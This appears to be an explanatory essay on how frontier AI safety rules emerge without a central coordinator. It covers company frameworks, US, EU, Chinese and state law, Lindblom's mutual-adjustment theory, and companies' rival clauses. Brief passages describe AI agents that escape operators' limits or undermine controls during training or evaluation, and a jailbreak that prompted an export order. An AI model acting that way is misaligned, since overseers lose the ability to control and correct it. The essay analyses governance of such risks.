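# How AI Companies and Regulators Settle Frontier Safety Rules Without a Central Coordinator

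## Who writes safety rules for the most advanced AI systems?

Frontier AI safety rules are the company policies, agreements and laws that govern how developers test, guard and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. No single body writes them. AI companies write some for themselves, and the European Union, China and some American states have written others into law. Government institutes and private testing organisations influence both through their findings when they examine models. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, but Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the states moving ahead without one that month.

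### Frontier models and the harms at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers need a way to define which models count. Several laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training (a one followed by 26 zeros). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would use the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This threshold is easy to apply because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model, but the count is only a rough guide to what the model can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no computation threshold. The US government uses a third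 approach, a category of "covered frontier model" that depends on skill at cyber operations and has a classified threshold.

The rules mostly address three kinds of severe harm. A model might give people without specialist training the help they need to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. It might find and exploit software flaws well enough for a small group to attack banks, hospitals or power grids. Or operators might lose control of an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools), so that it acts without instruction and gets around the limits they set. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

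These are not the harms that AI causes most often today. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh put crime, corrupted information and failures of critical systems first among present concerns, and they think the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. This makes regulation difficult, because regulators have statistics on car crashes and drug side effects, but for the worst AI harms they have mostly tests, most of which the developer runs.

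### What developers know that regulators do not

A developer's staff choose the training data, watch capabilities appear during training, run the first tests for dangerous ones, and often use the model inside the company before anyone else can. After release, they hold the records of what users do with it. An outsider who queries the finished product sees only its answers, through whatever safeguards the company has added. The developer Anthropic, for example, offered Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a limited group. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had certain safeguards lifted, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A regulator with an ordinary Fable 5 account would have learned rather little about what the underlying model could do.

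The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a fair inventory of the missing information, in the course of warning companies what closer cooperation with federal agencies might bring: more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). Accidents are another gap. In October 2026 President Trump set up a task force on AI, and its reported charter includes the question of whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Other governments are often no better placed. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked at 24 countries and found reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in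 fewer than 30% of them. (They worked from public information, so they may have missed confidential channels.)

A developer knows more than anyone else about the central question, which is what its new model can do and how well the safeguards hold. Everyone else starts from what the developer chooses or has to disclose. But the developer doesn't know its rivals' unreleased models, and an intelligence agency may know a good deal about hostile hackers that no company does.

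### The instruments

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The developer writes the framework itself and can change it later.

A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes to someone else, typically a government, and often together with competitors. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising safety policies, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence.) Signatories face no legal penalty for breaking such a promise, but it may still acquire some legal weight. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold &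 Porter expects commitments like these to shape, over time, what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out other frontier developers.

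A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, and it binds anyone it covers. A code of practice is subordinate to a statute and describes measures a company can use to show that it complies, as the EU's 2025 Code of Practice does for the AI Act. A technical standard describes an agreed method, such as how to run a test or measure a risk, and is binding only when a law, contract or regulator requires it. Official guidance often resembles a standard that has not been formally agreed. In 2026 NIST and two security agencies issued ten practices for cases where AI agents undermine their operators' controls during training or evaluation. The practices are voluntary, so a developer can ignore them without breaking the law. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps that include shutting down the behaviour, confirming containment before the agents resume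 work, and notifying the government.

### The actors

Frontier developers want to sell their models, keep up with competitors, and avoid both a disaster and a law they consider unworkable. Each developer can fully inspect its own models and decide not to release them, but it cannot fully inspect a rival's models or block their release.

Independent evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims. They want people to trust their findings, but they see only what the developer agrees to show them and cannot compel it to do anything.

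The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that evaluates frontier models to give ministers and the public some understanding of the risks. It relies on developers for access and has no statutory power to demand a model or block one.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with developers. Like its British counterpart, it lacks legal power. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British body's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By November 2026 it had a new name (CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in it), had no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report there informally. Some critics expect this to lead to political interference,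 while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and funding.

Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave other federal agencies a possible way to examine frontier models. Developers may offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, and that no outsider is positioned to catch a mistake. The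 White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not easily check the rest of the arrangement either.

The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the AI Act's rules for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. These enforcement powers began in August 2026.

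California, New York and Illinois want to protect their residents and are unwilling to wait for Congress. Each state sees what its law requires developers to disclose, and its attorney general can sue developers that break the law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business conduct. It can order companies to produce documents and sue a developer that misleads customers about safety, but it has no mandate to judge whether a model is too dangerous to exist. It has also proposed a statement on whether federal policy displaces state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center denies that the statement has a legal basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

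Congress can summon executives, subpoena records and pass a law creating any of the powers missing from the table below. Its members want different rules, from a light national standard to a ban on superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

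China's regulators, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, want domestic AI to grow under state supervision, and political control of content is a large part of what they mean by safety. A company must complete a security assessment and a filing before it launches a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, so the regulators can block a launch in China.

### Who can see, and who can stop a release

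The table shows the situation in December 2026. The Commerce Department's export controls have their own row because they turned out to matter more than their name suggests.

| Actor | Information | Power to demand changes | Power to stop a release | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Full view of its own models, little of rivals' | Over its own models | Its own models only | None over others |
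| Independent evaluators | What a developer agrees to show | None | None | None |
| UK AISI | Models that developers make available | None in law | None | None |
| CAISI | Models that developers make available | None in law | None | None |
| NSA and partner agencies, under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' early access, from volunteers | None under the order | None under the order | None under the order |
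| US Commerce Department, through export controls | No routine view of models | Indirect, as a condition of access | Can bar access by foreign nationals | Civil and criminal |
| European Commission's AI Office | Documents and model access from providers in the EU market | Yes | Yes, in the EU market | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, New York, Illinois | Disclosures under state law | Through duties in state law | No pre-release approval in California or New York | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York, from 2027: up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
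| FTC | Documents and reports on demand | Over unfair or deceptive conduct | Only through a case about such conduct | Mainly for breach of an order or rule |
| Congress | Hearings and subpoenas | By statute | By statute; none so far | As a statute provides |
| China's regulators | Assessments and filings for services in China | Yes | Yes, in China | Warnings, suspension, fines |

AI models cross borders, but no actor can both observe all the developers and stop any of them worldwide. Within the EU market, the AI Office has a fair amount of both powers. It can examine every provider that offers a general-purpose model there, American or Chinese, and it can order a model off the market. It cannot stop the same model from going on sale in Texas, and a model that a company trains and uses only on its own premises in California may never fall under its authority. China's regulators have comparable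 power over a different market and see little of the American laboratories.

The American government can stop a release. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order that disclaimed any licensing power, Anthropic received an export control directive to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality. Mondaq describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

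It is much less clear what the government knew when it acted. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's account in Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic believed the cause was a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. It told the press that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* describes the order in the context of an existing dispute between the company and the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Anthropic had obvious reasons to make the evidence sound weak. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process, and the advocacy group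 Americans for Responsible Innovation took a similar position. The disagreement was therefore more about procedure and evidence than about whether the government should have this power.

The table's columns leave out the damage a model can do before release, while its developer is still training it or using it internally. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would cover development and internal use as well as deployment, but it was still a proposal in December 2026. At that time, companies in the United States in practice decided for themselves whether to halt their training runs on safety grounds.

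Each of these actors has its own aims, sees only part of the field, and can change its rules in response to the others. Does this process produce adequate oversight of frontier AI, or does it leave partial views that nobody puts together?

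## How can actors coordinate when no one coordinates them?

Charles Lindblom developed political science's best-known theory of how separate actors can make good policy without a planner. He called the process "partisan mutual adjustment" and based his account mainly on the American federal government. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961), he listed thirteen habits of federal budgeting that most economists regarded as defects. For example, one committee approved a programme and another funded it, and Congress never voted on the budget as a whole. Lindblom thought the critics were judging these habits by an idea of rational choice learned from small problems, and had not shown that the habits led to bad results.

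### Why no planner can master the whole problem

*The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom, 1959) describes two ways an official could set policy on inflation. In the textbook method, he would rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth how much of another. He would then compare all possible policies, including abolishing prices and abolishing all public controls. In the second method, he would aim to keep prices level, allow for one or two other goals, and disregard most other values for the time being.

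Lindblom thought that nobody can follow the textbook method on a large problem. People can keep in mind and calculate only so much, and they never have all the information. The federal budget document of his day ran to 2,000 pages, and the committee hearings added many thousands more. Dividing the work among specialists helps, but somebody still has to fit the pieces together. The specialists also develop their own goals and sometimes mislead the people above them.

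People also disagree about what a policy is for. One legislator wants lower taxes for their own sake, while another sees a tax cut as a way to reach full employment. Elections don't settle this, because a vote for a candidate doesn't reveal which of the candidate's positions the voter liked. A planner therefore lacks clear instructions as well as knowledge. Two legislators with quite different aims can still agree on a policy such as a sales tax.

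Lindblom says officials cope by comparing a few policies that differ slightly from the present one and treating the choice as one in a long series. They also leave out many important consequences. He admitted that this looks shocking but defended it with an example. Suppose the president and his advisers agree on a large highway programme to help defence, traffic and economic development. They ignore its effects on toll-road profits, the balance of federal money between states, and churchgoing. The states and the toll-road authorities defend their interests in Congress, and the programme changes. Years later, churches notice that too many people are out driving on Sundays and try to win them back, perhaps without ever connecting the problem with the highways.

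In this account, each actor neglects some important value, but another eventually attends to it. Pal (2011), in *Assessing incrementalism*, summarises the idea as every important value having a watchdog. He quotes Lindblom's claim that the American system can often secure "a more comprehensive regard for the values of the whole society" than a deliberate attempt to consider everything.

### What counts as mutual adjustment

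Mutual adjustment is coordination in which each actor pursues its own aims and adapts to the others' moves, with no coordinator above them. Lindblom treated the idea most fully in *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965). According to Wikisum's *Lindblom*, a set of old student notes on that book, this kind of coordination doesn't require a person who coordinates, a dominant common purpose, or rules that fully prescribe how the participants deal with each other. The participants may well share some rules, however.

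A "partisan" here is anyone who pursues their own goals, which can be entirely public-spirited. A health agency that cares about disease and ignores traffic is a partisan for health. Lindblom counted decisions as "coordinated" if adjustments between them had to some degree prevented, reduced or outweighed the harm that one did to another, even if the outcome wasn't the best one available.

In *Two Different Ways of Doing Something*, Kolderie (1983) reports on a talk in Minnesota in which Lindblom gave the everyday example of a busy pavement, where people walk rapidly towards each other and pass without injury, though nobody tells them where to go. Suppose one walker is heading for the station and another for a shop. The first sees the second coming and moves to the right, so the second keeps straight on. If they both step the same way, they notice and correct it within a pace. Neither knows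 the other's destination or has a plan for the whole pavement. A custom of keeping right helps, but it doesn't cover what to do about a pram or a group of tourists. The walkers produce an orderly flow of people even though each wants only to get past.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described a similar process, in which independent decision-makers keep adjusting to each other until none of them needs to adjust further. But Lindblom understood Polanyi to assume that the participants recognise a common problem and deliberately cooperate on it. Lindblom dropped that assumption, so his partisans may disagree about what the problem is or see no common problem at all.

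### The kinds of adjustment

In 1961 Lindblom distinguished three types of adjustment. In atomistic adjustment, an actor ignores how its decision will affect others, and they adapt to the result. In deferential adjustment, an actor avoids policies that would hurt another group. In strategic adjustment, actors try to change each other's decisions. The 1965 book lists more types and divides them into two groups. An adjustment is adaptive when an actor changes its own decision to suit the circumstances, and manipulative when it tries to get another actor to change. The table gives the main types, with invented examples from regulation.

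| Kind | What the actor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive: taking decisions as given | Treats others' decisions as fixed facts | A company writes its safety report to fit a state law that it can't change |
| Adaptive: deferring | Keeps off another actor's ground | A state agency leaves tests for weapons risks to a federal office |
| Adaptive: calculating reactions | Chooses with others' likely responses in mind | A regulator drafts a narrow rule because it expects companies to challenge a broad one in court |
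| Manipulative: negotiation | Persuades, or trades threats and promises | A company stops opposing a bill when its sponsor removes a clause |
| Manipulative: reciprocity | Calls in a favour or creates one | A regulator accepts a foreign agency's test results because that agency accepted its own |
| Manipulative: compensation | Pays for the other side's loss | A government covers the cost of audits that small companies would otherwise resist |
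| Manipulative: acting first | Decides early, so that others must adapt | A state passes a law before the national legislature has agreed on one |

Negotiation in this sense includes argument between people who don't share values. Lindblom describes a senator who wants a tax cut and appeals to a colleague who favours high spending. The senator only needs to show how the cut would serve something the colleague already wants, without converting the colleague to low taxes as a goal.

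Some manipulation requires no conversation. One group can block or injure another directly, and the injured group may never find out who did it. Groups also work through third parties, for example by persuading the president to dismiss the head of an agency that obstructs them. The 1965 book also counts orders as manipulation. An official with legal authority over one matter can command others on that matter but may still have to bargain with them about everything else, so having some authority does not turn mutual adjustment into central control.

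### The argument and its four premises

Lindblom did not claim that any collection of self-interested actors would produce good policy. He wrote that the process had to meet "certain conditions", and that research had yet to define them. He compared the task to telling workable competition from monopoly. Four premises, which he discussed in different places and never put into one list, carry the argument that mutual adjustment can do better than a central planner:

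1. No one can master the whole problem.
2. Every important value has a defender who is able to act. (This is the watchdog premise.)
3. Steps are small, and people can correct errors.
4. Actors can see one another's moves, and none can impose its will on the rest.

If someone could understand the whole problem, most of the case against planning would disappear. A competent planner could find the best policy at once and spare the public years of bargaining and fixing flawed policies. People might still prefer mutual adjustment because they disagree about goals or distrust concentrated power, but they could no longer argue that a planner would inevitably miss too much.

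Without a planner, each value needs a watchdog, because each actor leaves out most of what matters and any value without a defender drops out of the policy. Lindblom required only that each interest have influence somewhere, not that it take part in every decision. But a defender needs the means to act, and a group that cares a great deal about a harm may have no vote, money or legal standing to do anything about it. Lindblom also acknowledged in the 1959 article that one agency might destroy a value before another could protect it, or despite the other's efforts, but he answered that planners lose important values too.

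This is why the size of the steps matters so much. People who knowingly ignore important consequences will make mistakes, but those mistakes are acceptable in this method because the next decision can correct them. Lindblom allowed that people might not act to protect a neglected value for a decade, until the danger to it became clear. Churches can survive a decade of Sunday driving, but that delay is far too long if the first mistake kills people or floods a valley.

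The premise that actors can see one another's moves is in slight tension with some of what Lindblom wrote. His 1961 paper lists among the advantages of mutual adjustment that nobody has to gather all the facts, and the churches in his example never trace their problem back to the highways. But according to Kolderie, Lindblom later agreed that participants in such a system need good information, and added that people in a hierarchy often have reasons to distort it. The two positions are consistent if each defender needs to see only the threats to its own value, and not what causes them. That requires much less information than the whole picture, but a defender still can't respond to a danger that only the actor creating it knows about.

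If one actor can impose its will, the others have to adapt, as pedestrians do when a lorry drives onto the pavement. The result then reflects one partial view, much as a central plan would, but unlike a planner, this actor never had the job of considering everyone's interests.

The argument needs all four premises because each addresses a problem that the others don't. A strong defender can't help if the first error is irreversible, and even an easily reversible error will persist if nobody notices it. Even when all four premises hold, they support only the claim that mutual adjustment can work well. Lindblom offered its benefits as hypotheses, and he inferred the quality of the policy from the quality of the process without measuring the policy directly.

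The economist Abram Bergson, who commented on the 1961 paper, doubted that officials could make even small choices without general principles. A minor government action may change prices and incomes across the economy, and an official needs some view of what those changes are worth. This is a fair point about the individual official. Lindblom's answer relies on what other people do afterwards, so it holds only if the watchdog premise does.

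### How it differs from similar arrangements

Lindblom pointed out in the Minnesota talk that decentralisation still implies a centre. A ministry that hands decisions to regional offices, for example, can usually take them back. Information flows into the centre of a centralised system and instructions flow out, whereas in mutual adjustment, Kolderie records, information passes between independent actors who do not all belong to a single organisation.

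Markets are the largest case of mutual adjustment, and much of Lindblom's confidence in it came from them. Food, energy and materials move around the world without anyone in overall charge. But people in markets adjust to each other mainly through prices, while government agencies, companies and legislatures also use laws, threats, favours and public argument. It is also usually harder to avoid a law than to decline to buy a product. Evidence that markets coordinate well therefore only partly supports the claim that politics does too.

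Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes and applies its own rules, so the term describes who makes them. Mutual adjustment is how rules and decisions from different sources come to fit each other. These sources may include regulators, courts and campaigners who do not want to leave the industry to regulate itself. A company's own safety policy can be part of this process, but if no outsider could respond to it, there would be self-regulation with very little mutual adjustment.

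The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom are the main figures behind polycentric governance, in which several partly independent authorities with overlapping reach make rules. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied the idea to American cities in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), arguing that having many local governments in one urban area need not be chaotic. Elinor Ostrom later studied people who share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, monitoring, graduated penalties and inexpensive ways to settle disputes.

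Polycentric governance is a structure, and mutual adjustment is one process that can occur within it. Its decision-making centres might also sign a joint agreement, take disputes to court or ignore each other. The successful groups Elinor Ostrom studied had more in common than Lindblom's partisans need to. Members of those groups depended on the same resource, knew it was limited, and often made rules for it together.

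A related term in international relations is "regime complex", meaning a set of partly overlapping international institutions that govern one subject with no agreed ranking among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced it in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) to describe how separate agreements on trade, farming, biodiversity and intellectual property all affected who could own and use plant genes. Robert Keohane and David Victor applied it to climate policy in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They placed regime complexes between a single comprehensive regime and complete fragmentation. They thought a loose arrangement could be more flexible and adapt better over time, but warned that it could become incoherent. Mutual adjustment among states is one way a regime complex can form. The term covers international institutions and agreements, so it mostly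 leaves out companies' internal policies and domestic laws.

### Informal coordination in Bay Area transit

Donald Chisholm's *Coordination Without Hierarchy* (1989) is a detailed study of the agencies that ran buses, trains and ferries around San Francisco Bay. Reformers had long argued that so many separate operators needed a single authority. The region had a transport planning commission, but it did not run the services. Chisholm found that the operators' staff had settled many practical problems among themselves through personal contacts, unwritten conventions and agreements between particular agencies.

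He argued that the reformers had overestimated how much the parts of the network depended on each other. Many problems involved only two or three operators, and the people responsible could deal with them without redesigning the whole network. He also drew on the political scientist Martin Landau, who held that some overlap between organisations makes a system more reliable.

The study is good evidence that real organisations can coordinate without a hierarchy over many years, but the conditions were rather favourable. The operators were public bodies that expected to deal with each other indefinitely, and their staff understood each other's work. Missed connections were visible the same day, and passengers usually only had to wait. Rivals with valuable secrets and a lot to lose might be less willing to contact each other.

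### Inertia and unequal power

The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror attacked the preference for small steps in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964). He argued that it makes sense only when present policy is broadly satisfactory and both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same over time. When a problem is new, experience with the old policy is a poor guide, and small changes may never lead to a good answer. Dror also worried that Lindblom had given officials a respectable excuse for doing very little.

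Lindblom replied most fully in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979). He argued that small steps can follow each other quickly, and that a rapid series of them can change a policy further than a grand reform that comes once in a generation or never passes. Small steps also meet less opposition because each one puts less at stake. This is a good answer to the charge of slowness, but a weaker one to Dror's point about new problems, where people may not know which direction to step in.

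Incrementalism also assumes that at least some change happens. Atkinson (2011), in *Lindblom's lament*, observes that Lindblom spent very little time on the possibility of doing nothing. Many political institutions make change easy to block. If several actors can each veto a proposal, their mutual adjustment may leave everything as it was.

In *Mixed-Scanning* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that partisans always differ in power, so without a centre to regulate the process for society as a whole, the results will favour the strongest and give too little to people who are poor or unorganised. He also thought that a few fundamental decisions, such as whether to go to war, set the direction for many smaller ones, and that small steps could go round in circles if nobody watched the direction. He proposed combining a broad, shallow look at the whole field with close study of the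 parts that seem to need it.

One of Lindblom's examples gives Etzioni some support. To show how two agencies can coordinate by exchanging promises, Lindblom cited the Pick-Sloan plan for the Missouri River, a bargain between the Army Engineers and the Reclamation Bureau. The dams that followed flooded large areas of Native American reservations, and the historian Michael Lawson describes in *Dammed Indians* (1982) how little say the tribes had. The agencies adjusted to each other successfully, but the people who lost their land had no defender strong enough to change the plan.

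Lindblom never claimed that every interest had a sufficiently powerful watchdog. In 1961 he defended some inequality of influence as necessary to keep powerful groups committed to constitutional government, though he admitted that this could turn into blackmail and thought it perhaps had in the fight against desegregation. His defence explains why an unequal bargain may be hard to avoid, but it doesn't make the bargain fair to those who lose by it. He later conceded more, above all about the privileged position of business in politics.

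Another difficulty is the substantial conflict that Wikisum notes between Lindblom's argument and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule can meet a short list of modest fairness conditions and always rank the options consistently. Richard McKelvey showed that when a majority votes on several issues at once, whoever controls the order of the votes can often get almost any result. Lindblom said in 1961 that governments need not be consistent, because society has no single set of preferences for them to follow, so Arrow's theorem is a weaker objection to his argument. McKelvey's result is harder to dismiss because it means an actor can dominate the outcome without visibly overpowering anyone, by deciding which choices come up and when.

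Researchers no longer treat Lindblom's method as a distinct school, but Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that its main components are flourishing, especially in computer science and operations research. These components are searching for improvements close to the present position, adapting repeatedly, and using many minds at once. Their success in other fields makes the general approach more credible, but it can't establish that a particular group of political actors meets the four premises.

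Lindblom said in Minnesota that when mutual adjustment fails, people tend to call for central control even though they could repair the mechanism. According to Kolderie's notes, he also said that someone has to design the rules of a legislature or a market and occasionally change them, which takes planning and some idea of how to manage the system as a whole. Even two walkers who pass each other without help depend on someone to decide where the pavement goes and keep lorries off it.

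## How do AI companies adjust their safety rules to one another?

AI companies started adjusting to each other's safety rules before any law required them to have any. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

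Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to test their models for severe risks and to put the necessary safeguards in place. They also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies at the time, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The March 2025 edition, published a month after the Paris deadline, lists twelve companies with policies, as does the December 2025 edition.

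These dates suggest that the companies were not simply copying each other. Nine of the twelve published after Seoul, all nine had done so within about a month of a deadline that governments had helped to set, and then the number stopped growing. By then, four more companies had signed the Seoul commitments, making twenty. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the twenty had published no framework, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind. Still, the first three frameworks gave governments a working example of what to ask the other companies for.

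Practices may also spread through competition for recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". This is plausible because a few hundred researchers can matter a great deal to a developer, but the evidence is Amodei's recollection of his own company's influence.

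The idea also reached China, in a looser form. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes promises to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. This framework is much closer to the American documents, but the two organizations offered it as an example that developers could choose to adopt.

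### Common risks, different consequences

The twelve frameworks are most alike in the dangers they list. According to METR's December 2025 table, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, eleven cover cyberattacks, and six cover AI that automates AI research. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards.

The companies' thresholds look similar, but they use different baselines. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a baseline without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a competitor released a model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, the 2021 baseline wouldn't change, so a new OpenAI model with the same skill would still reach the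 "High" threshold. But Meta could argue that its own model no longer enables anything unique.

The frameworks differ more in the responses they require. All twelve include deployment safeguards, but METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and during development for a model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold. Meta commits to stopping development if it can't mitigate a critical risk. Amazon's development team "will apply appropriate safeguards", which leaves the team to judge what is appropriate. METR checked whether each provision existed but didn't grade its strength, so the totals probably make the frameworks look more alike than they are.

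Company executives make the decision in the frameworks that specify who decides. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy assigned it to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve documents, but it defines this element as an intention to set up oversight, which is much weaker than giving an outsider a veto.

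Lists of risks have spread further among AI companies than firm rules about when to stop. This isn't surprising, because a company can copy a list with little effort, and a shared list makes it easier for outsiders to compare developers, while a firm rule could force the company to give up a product launch.

### The clauses about rivals

Several developers' frameworks also include a rival clause, which lets the developer change its safeguards in response to what a competitor has released or done.

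OpenAI has the most detailed provision for adjusting its rules to those of other developers. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, the company may lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, and it promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

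Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, from May 2025, had a similar clause in a footnote. If a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 is vaguer. The company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

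Meta's test of what a model would "uniquely enable" can work as a rival clause even though it names no rival, as the pathogen example shows. xAI has less need for such a clause because it has made few firm commitments that it might later want to withdraw. It introduces its 2025 framework as an outline of the thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

These differences matter if one company's relaxation can justify another's. Suppose companies A and B both have OpenAI's clause, and B weakens its safeguards. A may then weaken its own, but only to a level slightly above B's. B can't cite A as a reason to go lower, because A is still more careful, so the weakening stops there. Google DeepMind's clause sets no such minimum. If both companies had that clause, B could cite A's relaxation to weaken its safeguards further, A could then cite B's, and the cycle could continue.

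OpenAI's floor holds only if companies can compare safeguards, but no developer can fully inspect a rival's. The standard of "rigorously confirm" is therefore hard to meet, and a company in a hurry may be tempted to accept weaker evidence.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company promised instead to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, publish a roadmap of safety goals, and issue regular Risk Reports on its models.

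Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Politics in Washington had turned against regulation. The company also thought it could not meet the strictest security requirements without help from government and the rest of the industry. The policy's main argument is that if careful companies stopped and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

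Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, told Time that he understood the reasoning behind the change but saw it as more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that moving away from fixed thresholds could let danger rise gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm.

Making a pledge to pause depend on having a lead creates another problem. A company that is far ahead loses least by pausing. In a close race, a company loses more by pausing and is more tempted to cut corners, but the new policy no longer requires a pause in that situation. The best defence of Anthropic is that its old promise may never have been believable. If everyone expected the company to abandon it under pressure, competitors had no reason to change their own plans in response, and dropping it was at least honest.

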